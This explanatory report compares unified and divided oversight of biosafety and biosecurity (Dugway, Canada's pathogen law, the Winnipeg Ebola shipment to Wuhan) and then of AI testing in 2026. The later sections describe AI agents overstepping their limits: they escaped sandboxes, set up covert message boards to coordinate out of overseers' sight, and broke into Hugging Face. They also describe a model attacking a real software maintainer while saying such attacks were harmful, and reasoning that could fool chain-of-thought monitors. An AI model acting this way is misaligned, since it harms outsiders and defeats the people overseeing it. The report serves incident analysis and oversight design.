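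Most of the other divisions were between organizations, such as NIH and the FDA, or between the four military chains of command. These divisions would have remained if each organization had merged its safety and security staff. A merger would also not have fixed the problems at Dugway, where both functions were weak. The Army's investigators faulted Dugway's leaders for failing to ensure that the biosafety officer was qualified and for failing to maintain video surveillance.

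The failures of independence are clearer. Dugway's managers decided whether to investigate their own mishaps and how to describe them to headquarters. The CDC helped to run the programme that regulated its own laboratories. After the anthrax accident, it recognized the problem and handed the investigation to the agriculture department "to avoid potential conflicts of interest", according to Lincoln Daily News (2014). The agriculture department also investigated the bird flu accident, but it had its own conflict in that case because its poultry laboratory had received the virus and had given no sign of planning to report it.

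Some of the reforms consolidated scattered units without making their overseers more independent. *Military Labs Are Too Careless With Deadly Diseases* (McKenna, 2016) describes how the Defense Department is reorganizing oversight of its own laboratories. Giving the Secretary of the Army responsibility for biosafety should help the four laboratories adopt common methods, but three of the four belong to the Army, so the Army is still mostly overseeing itself. The joint inspections with the CDC or the agriculture department are a better safeguard because they bring in people from outside the military.

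The FDA responded to the smallpox discovery by creating a central office for laboratory safety in 2017, but the office lacked independence from the start. GAO's *Laboratory Safety* (2020) found that the office's director ranked below the heads of the centres whose laboratories it oversaw, and that its staff could not inspect those laboratories unannounced. The office also had to negotiate with the centres every year for much of its money.

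HHS agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations, and in 2024 the FDA changed its rules to allow unannounced inspections. But as of December 2025 the agency was still trying to get all of the office's funding from Congress. In 2024 it reported that the office had $5.6 million from Congress and approval for another $1.79 million from a fund that the centres and another FDA division that the office oversees pay into. Until Congress provides the full amount, the centres will retain some influence over how many inspectors the office can afford.

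## Joint management of safety and security in Canada and in WHO guidance

Canada regulates laboratory accidents and theft under one law, with one licence and one main regulator. WHO recommends a similar arrangement, and some American biosafety experts want one for the United States. In a well-documented case that tested the Canadian system, a government laboratory in Winnipeg shipped live Ebola and Henipah viruses to Wuhan, China, in March 2019, eight days after investigators had recommended a formal inquiry into the scientist who initiated the shipment.

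### WHO's two tiers

WHO regards biosafety and biosecurity as a continuum, and its 2024 guidance makes the same bodies responsible for both. Within an institution, the biosafety committee (IBC) reviews proposed work for the risk of accidents and misuse before it starts. The committee can reject a project if the potential harm outweighs the expected benefit, and it reads manuscripts about high-consequence research before the scientists submit them. Its members should understand cybersecurity, law, ethics and building maintenance as well as microbiology, and its chair must be independent of the research under review. In 2011, such a committee would have had to consider both whether anyone should make a bird flu virus that spreads between ferrets and whether the laboratory could contain it.

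WHO allows one biosafety officer to run both programmes and expects this to be common. It also accepts that an institution with a lot of dangerous research may want a separate biosecurity officer and committee, provided the two teams communicate and cooperate well. WHO's joint model therefore does not require a full merger.

A national regulator, ideally independent of other authorities, oversees the institutions. It lists the materials that need control, keeps a register of who holds them and inspects the holders. The committees report new findings to the regulator, which can then reassess a microbe and change the list. This reporting is meant to correct the main weakness of lists, that they cover only known dangers, but it still depends on the scientist doing the work noticing a change and telling someone.

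WHO concedes that some countries could not put the whole scheme in place. It also warns that very strict national rules could drive projects, jobs and funding to countries with little oversight.

Laboratories can also adopt ISO 35001, a voluntary international standard for managing biosafety and biosecurity risks together. Like other management standards, it focuses less on specific equipment than on a cycle in which managers assess the risks, put controls in place, check whether the controls work and correct what doesn't. *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States* (Gillum, Moritz and Koblentz, 2024) recommends promoting the standard internationally.

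### Canada's single licence

The Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009) has a single stated purpose, to establish a "safety and security regime" for dangerous microbes and toxins. It came fully into force in December 2015 and covers universities, hospitals and private companies. It applies to microbes on an official registry and to unlisted ones that pose at least a moderate risk to human health. A privately funded start-up like the one in the American example would need a licence to work with its dangerous but unlisted bacterium.

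The Minister of Health issues the licences, and the Public Health Agency of Canada (PHAC) runs the system through its Centre for Biosecurity. The table combines the numbers in the *PHAC Biosecurity Program Annual Report 2018–2019* with the conditions in Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Regulations* (2015).

| | Licences, 2018–2019 report | Longest licence | Security clearance for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
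| **Risk Group 2** (moderate risk to individuals) | 916 | Five years | No |
| **Risk Group 3** (high risk to individuals, low to the public) | 65 | Three years, or five for prions | For most agents on an international export-control list |
| **Risk Group 4** (high risk to both) | 2 | One year | For agents on the same list |
| **Toxins that could serve as weapons** | 3 | Three years | Above a set quantity |

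A scientist who applies for a research licence must have a plan for managing both biosafety and biosecurity risks. The licence holder must tell the minister without delay about any suspected accidental release, related illness, theft or missing material. Prosecutors cannot use the report in a criminal case against the person who made it, unless that person lied or showed reckless disregard for others. This protection removes one reason to keep quiet, though it isn't quite the no-fault system that advisers recommended for American laboratories.

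Every licence names a biological safety officer, who must know both the biosafety and the biosecurity standards. The officer arranges training, inspects the laboratory and helps investigate releases, illnesses and thefts. Staff must tell the officer before they arrange to import, export or transfer a pathogen. They must also give written notice if they intend to make a pathogen more virulent, more transmissible or harder to treat. One person therefore hears about spills, missing vials and experiments that could be misused.

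The officer need not be independent of the research. The officer reports breaches to the licence holder, and a licence applicant may even designate themselves as the officer. The licence holder must not obstruct the officer's work, but the regulator is a stronger check because it can suspend a licence immediately if the danger is serious and imminent. That check is weaker for the Winnipeg laboratory because PHAC runs both the laboratory and the regulatory programme. The CDC has a similar problem with its own laboratories.

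Canada reserves its strictest personnel checks for people who work with the biological agents most suitable for weapons. An applicant for a clearance submits fingerprints and lists five years of addresses and employers. The government checks the person's finances, criminal record and police intelligence files, and obtains an assessment from the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, the country's domestic intelligence agency. Officials also consider whether someone could induce the applicant to do harm. These checks go well beyond the FBI's check of American scientists against a list of disqualifications. A clearance lasts up to five years, and only 439 were active in March 2019. People without a clearance can enter the restricted rooms if a cleared colleague, who may supervise only one visitor at a time, supervises them continuously.

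Canada's system is not completely unified, since the Canadian Food Inspection Agency regulates animal pathogens under different but similar rules. It shares a biosafety standard with the Public Health Agency of Canada, and the two agencies jointly wrote a guideline on dual-use research, *Risk management for dual-use potential in life science research* (2026).

### Ebola and Henipah viruses to Wuhan

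The National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg works with the most dangerous human viruses, including Ebola and the henipaviruses, some of which cause fatal brain infections. Xiangguo Qiu had worked there since 2003, and in May 2018 she shared a national award for discovering an Ebola treatment. Her husband, Keding Cheng, was a biologist there.

The fullest public account of the case is *The Nexus Between Science and National Security in Canada* (2024), by the House of Commons Special Committee on the Canada–People’s Republic of China Relationship. In August 2018 CSIS briefed PHAC's security staff on the signs of an insider threat, and PHAC then named Qiu and Cheng as possible concerns. In September PHAC learned that a Chinese patent listed Qiu as an inventor and might contain work from the Winnipeg laboratory. In October a visiting researcher who worked under Qiu tried to leave the laboratory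 with ten tubes in two bags. Later that month Cheng and a visitor tried to leave with two foam containers, which Cheng insisted were empty.

PHAC's president heard about the allegations in December and approved a fact-finding investigation by a private firm, Presidia Security Consulting. On 23 March 2019 the firm recommended formal investigations of both scientists. On 31 March the laboratory sent the viruses to the Wuhan Institute of Virology on a commercial Air Canada flight. Qiu had initiated the transfer, and PHAC had authorized it. Officials told the committee that the transfer complied with the pathogen law and the biosafety regulations.

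Qiu and Cheng kept full access to the laboratory until 5 July 2019, when police escorted them out. CSIS finished its assessments a year later and concluded that Qiu had lied in her screening interview and had given at least two employees of a Chinese institution access to the laboratory. She had also applied to a Chinese government talent programme through the Wuhan institute. Her application listed a visiting professorship that she had left off her English CV, at an institute of China's military medical academy. CSIS judged that Cheng, too, might disclose sensitive information if he returned to work.

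PHAC dismissed both scientists in January 2021. They had filed grievances calling the process unfair, which PHAC denied. In May 2024 the police investigation was still open, and the couple had reportedly moved to China.

Witnesses disagreed about whether PHAC and CSIS had acted quickly enough. Richard Fadden, a former director of CSIS, said that labour rules and constitutional rights would have slowed any dismissal, but that managers should have restricted the scientists' physical access much earlier. David Vigneault, the director of CSIS at the time of the hearings, said his colleagues considered the process fairly quick. He and the prime minister's security adviser explained that the first concerns, such as breaches of policy on patents and visitors, had looked like administrative matters rather than a threat to national security.

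### Did the joined system fail?

The shipment appears to have met the pathogen law's requirements. Under the regulations, an exporter must take reasonable care to confirm that the recipient will follow its own country's biosafety and biosecurity standards. A shipment can meet this requirement even if the sender has undisclosed ties to the recipient. Matthew Gilmour, who headed the laboratory at the time, told the committee that the concern then was "assurance on things like biosafety". He was uneasy about the transfer because he did not know the Wuhan laboratory well, not because Qiu was involved.

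Meanwhile, other people were handling the allegations about Qiu, which went to PHAC's security division and then to Presidia and CSIS. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, PHAC's president said that staff who need clearances go through both the government's general security screening and a separate clearance under the pathogen law. The biological safety officer should have heard about the shipment in advance, but the officer's listed duties did not include checking whether the exporter was under investigation.

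Personnel security was therefore only partly outside the joined system. The pathogen law has its own clearances, and the government can suspend one when it receives relevant new information. A licence holder can also bar a cleared person from the laboratory and must then inform the minister. Managers could therefore have used the joined system to restrict access without waiting for CSIS to finish, but nobody did so before July 2019.

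The initial clearance screening also had limits. Applicants must disclose stays abroad of more than 90 days, but Qiu's two approved trips to China in 2017 lasted about two weeks or less. During the first, she gave a talk at the Wuhan institute, which paid for that part of the trip. She acknowledged that PHAC had not known about it. A form that staff fill in every few years is unlikely to reveal this kind of relationship, whichever office reads it.

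A closer merger might have stopped the shipment. An officer who knew about both the transfer and Presidia's recommendation would have had good reason to delay the shipment for a few weeks. The officer would have needed to know only that an investigation was likely, without seeing Qiu's file. But PHAC could have achieved the same result with two separate offices and a rule that the security office must approve every export of a dangerous pathogen.

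The case is less clear on independence. PHAC reported its own scientists to CSIS and hired outside investigators, a much better response than Dugway's managers had to their mishaps. But PHAC also employed Qiu, ran and regulated the laboratory, and approved the transfer. Fadden put more weight on culture, saying that departments without a national security mission focus on policy, operations and science and neglect security.

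Canada has since added security measures to its joint system for safety and security. Health Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024) lists X-ray checks at the laboratory's entrance, stricter vetting of visitors and mandatory written agreements for transferring materials. A Science Security Committee now reviews every collaboration. PHAC's president said that a transfer like the one in 2019 would now go through two more layers of review. The president also said that the new reviews cover everyone's affiliations, to avoid singling out scientists of Chinese origin.

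Parliament and the regulator have also changed the rules for other laboratories. Since 5 January 2026, laboratories with Risk Group 4 pathogens have had to follow the Government of Canada's *Biosecurity Addendum to the Canadian Biosafety Standard, Third Edition*, which covers personnel, transfers and information. According to the Public Health Agency of Canada, it applies to the whole premises, not only the sealed laboratory. In March 2026 Parliament amended the pathogen law for the first time since 2015. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Government of Canada strengthens oversight and security* (2026) says the amendments improve security screening and lower the threshold for reporting incidents. They also added the theft of sensitive information to the law's preamble. Several of the suspicions about Qiu concerned information rather than vials.

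The committee made 12 recommendations. It wanted Canada to send the most dangerous pathogens only to laboratories in trusted countries and to treat its level 4 laboratories as part of the national security system. It also asked the government to study creating a liaison between CSIS and PHAC so that scientists understand classified warnings. Gilmour said he should have had more briefings from CSIS and PHAC's security officer. Even a country that combines laboratory safety and security needs such a liaison, because its intelligence service will remain separate.

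### What a comparison of rules can show

On paper, Canada's rules compare well with American guidance. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) identified ten components of good practice in the American biosafety manual, such as risk assessment, training and inventory management, and looked for similar language in the published rules of ten other G20 members. According to CIDRAP's summary of the results, *Federal report*, Canada matched all ten components and Japan matched none. Three members had nothing comparable on biosecurity programmes, four had nothing on inventories, and five had nothing on protecting sensitive information. For the most dangerous agents, the rules of Australia, Canada and China came closest to the American precautions.

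GAO compared documents and did not evaluate whether governments enforce their rules or how strong the standards are. A country could match every component and still have careless laboratories. Countries with few matches might also protect their laboratories in ways that GAO's list does not cover. GAO notes that some members may have documents it could not obtain.

The comparison is little help in deciding whether to merge safety and security. The United States divides the work among several agencies, but it matches all ten components automatically because GAO took them from an American manual. Canada also matches all ten, with a largely unified system, so either arrangement can evidently produce good written rules. The Winnipeg scientists also kept their access for months under the same Canadian law, though GAO reviewed more recent versions of the rules.

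### The case for one American agency

Gillum and colleagues detail the proposal to replace the divided American system with a National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency. The agency would take over the select agent programme, import permits for biological materials and the rules on shipping infectious substances. It would merge the national biosafety manual and NIH's guidelines into one set of standards, and oversee dual-use research and the care of laboratory animals.

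It would also do things that no federal body does now. Its rules would cover private laboratories whether or not they have federal grants. It would keep a national register of all level 3 and level 4 laboratories, run a central system for reporting incidents and operate a hotline for whistleblowers. Its investigators would examine accidents and security breaches and share the lessons. It would pay for research that tests which precautions work, with less hazardous substitutes in place of dangerous microbes.

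The strongest practical argument for the agency is that some laboratories currently go unnoticed. Gillum and colleagues cite a company in Reedley, California, that stored human pathogens illegally and without proper precautions. Officials discovered it by luck. An owner determined to hide would not have registered, but a clear duty to register would have given inspectors a rule to enforce, and neighbours or workers could have reported the company to a hotline.

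A single agency would also reduce duplicate reviews like those in the tularemia example, and companies would know whom to ask about an unusual experiment. An inspector who checked both safety and security would be more likely to ask how a laboratory proves that its anthrax is dead.

Gillum and colleagues also want the agency to be independent. It would have its own funding, sit outside any organization that funds life-science research, and do no high-risk research. At present, the CDC and the agriculture department run the select agent programme, which regulates some of their own laboratories, and NIH both funds research and writes biosafety rules. An independent agency would remove these conflicts of interest. However, Congress could make the existing regulators more independent without merging them, or merge them inside a department that funds research. If the new agency performed well,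 its independence and its power over private laboratories might explain more of the improvement than the merger.

The proposal would be hard to carry out. Congress would have to pass new laws, move staff and money out of several agencies, and pay for work that nobody does now. Gillum and colleagues expect resistance from people who oppose any new government agency and from groups that want to stay unregulated. They also worry that Congress might act only after a serious accident, when it would be more likely to write a hasty law.

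### Objections to merging

A regulator responsible for both safety and security may not have enough security specialists, as happened in Canada. *Major gaps in Canada’s rules for high-security labs, federal experts warned* (Reevely, 2023) describes an internal presentation from June 2022 in which two senior PHAC officials wrote that the agencies overseeing Canada's laboratories lacked the expertise to monitor physical security and cybersecurity. The officials knew of 34 high-containment laboratories being planned, built or renovated, 31 of them outside direct federal control, and expected annual inspections to rise by half if all 34 projects went ahead.

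The shortage of security specialists is good evidence that a merger on paper does not produce a balanced staff, but weaker evidence that the merger caused it, because a separate security regulator might have been just as short of money and candidates. The remedy may be to hire or borrow security specialists for the joint body. When Reevely asked about the shortage, PHAC replied that it works closely with the government's security agencies.

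In a joint agency, one aim can also crowd out the other. Security is often the one neglected, judging by how American practitioners in the 2024 survey divided their time. But safety was apparently neglected in the early years of the select agent programme, which Congress had strengthened after the anthrax letters. A joint agency's founders, and any scandal that prompted them to create it, will probably influence its priorities for years. Giving each aim its own budget and a senior person responsible for it would help, but it would also bring back some of the division that the merger was meant to remove.

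Critics could also object that a single regulator is a single point of failure. If it accepted a faulty method for killing anthrax, every laboratory in the country might use that method with official approval. Under a divided system, a second reviewer might catch the mistake. But this protection is often weaker than it looks. Several bodies inspected or supervised Dugway, and none noticed that its tests were inadequate. A second reviewer helps only if it checks something the first did not or has a different reason to be careful. WHO's two tiers preserve some of this protection, because a local committee and a national regulator both review the work.

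Finally, a merger would put the conflict between openness and secrecy inside one agency. Staff who handle both accident reports and security investigations might withhold everything to protect their careers. The Winnipeg case shows how long such secrecy can last. Between March and June 2021, the House of Commons and its committee ordered the government four times to hand over documents about the dismissals. The government refused and took the Speaker of the House to court. Parliament received most of the material only in February 2024, after a panel of arbiters reviewed it and decided that the government could release it with fewer redactions.

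That dispute was about a personnel investigation, so it doesn't prove that a joint agency would hide accidents. The US has no joint agency, yet its government already keeps accident notifications from select agent laboratories confidential. A new agency could have one team that publishes accident reports with names and locations removed, and another that investigates people. Before any embarrassing case occurs, Congress would need to specify in the founding law which reports go to which team.

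## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and other AI test failures of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own by running commands and using tools. OpenAI staff had seen agents evading their restrictions in May and June. Merging teams might help if those warnings failed because one team didn't tell another, but it would help much less if the people who had the warnings misjudged them.

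### Who knew what at OpenAI

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that stop its public models from helping with hacking. It ran the test in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared internal service for downloading software packages.

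In training runs in May, agents that were supposed to work separately began using this service to leave each other notes. In the first note, an agent asked for a missing file. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI calls the growing collection of notes a message board. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say which team this was or whom the team told.

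On 27 June a security tool alerted staff to agents scanning the internal research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. When OpenAI later investigated, it found that agents had gained administrator rights over the service on 26 June.

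Heavy traffic from the agents knocked the service offline late on 4 July. The next day responders opened a security incident, found evidence of an administrator-level break-in and revoked the agents' credentials. They rebuilt the service without the weaknesses they had found, and the rebuild incidentally wiped the message board. The leaders of the response did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

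By the next day, agents had set up a new message board and reached the internet again. Many were working on tasks that may have been impossible. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents went looking for answers at Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an outside review by two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research. The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents used the new board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 joined the attack.

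Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July another security alert at OpenAI led responders to the agents, which gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems the same day. On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of these credentials because of the attack. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

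This account of who knew what comes from OpenAI. Its agreement with METR and Redwood limited them to examining the agents' behaviour, and excluded OpenAI's safeguards and investigation process. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, covers the missed warnings but relies on the same technical report. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, so a fuller record may emerge.

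### Did the warnings fail to travel, or did people misjudge them?

The response of 5 July is the best evidence for a communication failure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first understood the Hugging Face break-in "primarily as a security issue". OpenAI later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies because their tasks were hard.

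The responders seem to have made the same mistake earlier in the month. They treated the takeover of the package service as an intrusion through a faulty program, so they fixed the program. But agents had been looking for ways around their restrictions since May. When OpenAI put agents back to work on the same kind of task on 7 July, anyone who knew this history would have had reason to expect them to look for another weakness, and the agents found one in about a day.

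The people who answered the security alert on 27 June learned about the message board eight days before the leaders opened their incident. Either they did not pass this on, or it did not register with the leaders. In both cases the information was lost among people who were all responding to security alerts, so poor communication between alignment and security staff does not explain this failure.

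The on-call staff also had enough information to stop the run. They knew that agents were communicating through an unapproved channel and moving through the network. OpenAI does not say why the staff let the run continue, but the reason could have been innocent. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan networks and attack software, so an alert about scanning could look like a sign that the test was working.

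The leaders had less excuse on 7 July. They were unaware of the messages, but they knew that agents had taken over an internal service with administrator rights. That was a good reason to keep the tests switched off until someone understood why the agents had done it.

OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, it wrote "should have". "Should have" seems right for 27 June.

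Monitoring was also weak. The models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and OpenAI used other models to check this text for signs of misbehaviour. These monitors covered many of OpenAI's training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests in this incident. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

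That estimate is plausible because the agents' reasoning was often blunt. One agent wrote that the group was attacking a third party and that this was "arguably unauthorized". But the estimate may be a little generous, since OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. The next group of agents may misbehave in a way that nobody has tuned a monitor to catch.

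Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also blames a lack of monitoring. He told Scientific American that the incidents that summer at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute had different causes, but that nobody was monitoring any of the tests. At OpenAI, nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning, although security tools did raise alerts.

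Both explanations are partly right, but misjudgement and weak monitoring account for more of what happened. Poor communication best explains why the leaders were willing to resume testing on 7 July. It does not explain why staff who knew about the message board let the run continue in June, or why nobody noticed the new board for 11 days in July.

### What merging the teams could have changed

| | What staff knew | What a merged team might have changed |
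|---|---|---|
| **Late May** | Agents were leaving messages and reaching the internet | Security specialists would probably have heard about it and could have closed the route |
| **27 June** | Agents were using a message board and moving through the network | A colleague who remembered May might have recognized a pattern, but the team could still have let the run continue |
| **5 to 7 July** | Agents had taken over an internal service | Leaders would have been more likely to learn about the messages before tests resumed |
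| **8 to 18 July** | Staff had not noticed the new message board or their agents' part in the break-in | Very little, unless the team had also extended its monitors to these tests |

The benefits in the table depend on someone recording what the internal team saw in May and someone else reading it. Separate teams with a shared incident log could have achieved those benefits, while a merged team without a log might not have, particularly if the people on call in June had not been at work in May.

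Mixing the two kinds of specialist would not necessarily have made the team more cautious. Alignment researchers often see models cheat. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its trainers did not intend, as a long-standing problem that affects all the leading language models. A researcher used to such cheating might have found the message board interesting but not alarming. A security specialist might have worried more about which systems the agents could reach, or might have dismissed the activity because no outsider was involved.

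Whether merging the alignment and security teams would have helped also depends on who could stop a test. OpenAI does not say whether the on-call staff answered to the research side or needed its permission to end a run. It has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that this was unclear before. If the researchers who wanted the results had the final say, merging the teams would not have changed that.

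### OpenAI's remedy

OpenAI moved staff onto security, safety and alignment work that summer, but its remedy for missed warnings is a new procedure. It is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol will list the kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents, and will specify which teams must respond. It will apply whether a monitor or an employee notices the behaviour.

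Under these rules, the internal team that saw the messages and the internet access in May would have had to report them, and would not have needed to decide whether they were an alignment or security problem.

OpenAI has also connected its reasoning monitors to an alarm system:

1. When a monitor finds something concerning, the system notifies security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes.
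2. The most severe alerts, such as an agent crossing a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. The people who receive the page can end the experiment.
3. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity.
4. OpenAI is building tools to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

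Under the 30-minute rule, responders would need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it. Paging the teams together also means nobody has to decide whether to forward an alert to another department. The teams remain separate, but they receive the same information at the same time for the most serious alerts.

The events of 19 July show why a time limit matters. The security alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37. In the roughly five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Pausing the runs at 12:33, 30 minutes after the alert, would have prevented this.

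However, OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule as part of its system for monitoring models' reasoning, while the alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from a conventional security tool. The new protocol is supposed to cover security signals as well, and it will work much better if the 30-minute limit also applies to them.

It also matters what responders count as a false positive. The alert of 27 June was accurate, because agents were scanning the network. But a responder looking for outside intruders could have called it false, since the source was OpenAI's own test. To prevent this, OpenAI would need to define a false positive as an alert about agents that had stayed within their limits.

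False alarms could also weaken the rule. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors for all training and testing in which its strongest models use tools. If these monitors often page people about harmless behaviour, the people will learn to dismiss alerts quickly, and they can find an excuse for doing so within half an hour.

The protocol will also specify who has the authority to make the main decisions in an incident, including pausing a test, isolating systems, warning outsiders and approving a restart. The rule on restarts might have made the most difference in July, when OpenAI resumed testing two days after discovering the takeover. OpenAI's report lists the decisions without naming the people who will make them. If the head of the research project can approve a restart, the procedure will be clearer than before but no more independent. OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee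 oversees the remedies, but it is too remote to decide within 30 minutes whether to stop a test.

### Filters that blocked the investigators

In July, other companies' safeguards hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff used AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' misuse filters blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

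The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and ran it on their own computers, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, so the filters evidently did not delay it for long. A smaller company without the hardware or expertise to run such a model might have had to do the work by hand.

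Filters of the kind that a lab's safety team builds had hindered a security team at another company, while the attacking agents ran with their own filters switched off. The filters that hindered the security team were working as intended, because they are supposed to stop requests to explain a working attack. If they let through anyone who claimed to be investigating a break-in, attackers would make the same claim.

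Merging a lab's safety and security teams would not solve this, because the investigators worked for a customer. Providers need to know who a customer is before an emergency. OpenAI's trusted access programme gives approved defenders wider use of its models for security work, and OpenAI (2026) reports adding Hugging Face after the attack. Security staff could still help their safety colleagues by telling them what investigators typically need to submit and checking that approval takes less time than an attack.

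Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. It advises other companies to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. That is sensible, but defenders may then have to rely on models weaker than the best commercial ones.

### The UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5

A similar gap can open between organizations when one builds a model and another tests it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that examines advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it was testing several models' hacking skills on simulated networks. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

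Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the 122 runs acted against real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to its model Claude Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Anthropic called the behaviour severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

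AISI's *Incident Report* says that AISI's security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's actions within minutes, and AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert. Separate security and testing teams can therefore work together quickly. But AISI's alert was probably easier to interpret than OpenAI's of 27 June, because the agent was clearly acting on the outside world. The agents had also been misbehaving for up to three days before anyone noticed.

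AISI ran the test and controlled the internet connection, but Anthropic had trained the model. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. AISI was therefore relying partly on Anthropic's training to keep the test safe, much as security at Dugway relied on a laboratory test to confirm that anthrax was dead.

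As at OpenAI, better communication would have helped at AISI, but the people in charge already had good reasons to be cautious. In an earlier analysis of hacking tests, AISI had found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat. And OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action in AISI's test. AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider the risk of internet access as models improved, and that it had not built real-time monitoring for the test.

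In October, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of why the model behaved this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether Mythos 5 attacked because it had mistaken the maintainer for part of the test. They returned to the point just before it submitted the malicious code and inserted as many as 16 pieces of information into the summary that served as its memory of earlier work. These indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation.

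With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's scope. Yet with all 16 additions, it continued the attack every time. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts. Five of the six other models in the experiment also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm.

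A tester who relied on questioning the model would therefore have got reassuring answers while running a dangerous test. The result also points to a weakness in OpenAI's remedy, because a 30-minute rule helps only if the monitor raises an alert. Mythos 5's reasoning often included bad arguments that its targets were simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning can make misbehaviour look legitimate to a monitor. They cite a separate incident that Anthropic had analysed, in which the company's own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour for this reason.

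The AISI researchers could not establish why the model's actions differed from its answers. Anthropic's alignment training may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, but checking this would require detailed information about the training. Merging AISI with Anthropic would not be a sensible way to get that information, since AISI's assessments are valuable largely because it is independent of the developer.

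AISI and Anthropic instead agreed on terms for sharing evidence. A few researchers at each organization could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted versions. The two organizations also discussed their findings, so their investigations were not fully independent. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an outside review.

Such cooperation still depends on the developer's willingness. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released its next version in September without giving it to AISI beforehand, the first time it had skipped this step. The timing does not show that the July incident was the reason. AISI included Mythos 5.1 in its simulated experiments only after the model was on the market.

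Other tests failed because the tester had basic facts wrong. Anthropic found four incidents in hacking tests built by a single outside partner. The instructions described the model's environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the real internet. Someone could have found the error by checking the connection before the test began, but not by learning more about the model's alignment.

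AISI has since changed its tests so that their safety depends less on how the developer trained the model. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. AISI is also introducing monitors that can block an agent's actions as they happen, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. AISI (2026) now says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

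## How AI labs divide alignment, safety and security work

In July 2026, the month its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI put its safety teams under an executive who also has a senior role in research. Its managers argued that safety staff should help shape a model from early on. Critics replied that safety staff who report to research have less power to hold a model back. Anthropic and Google DeepMind arrange the work differently. None of the three labs publishes a full organization chart, and much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's reporting lines comes from a memo that a journalist saw.

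### OpenAI's teams from 2023 to early 2026

By the end of 2023, OpenAI had three teams working on the safety of its models. Safety Systems mostly tried to prevent misuse of released models. Preparedness assessed whether the next models could help cause a catastrophe. Superalignment looked for ways to control future systems much more capable than people.

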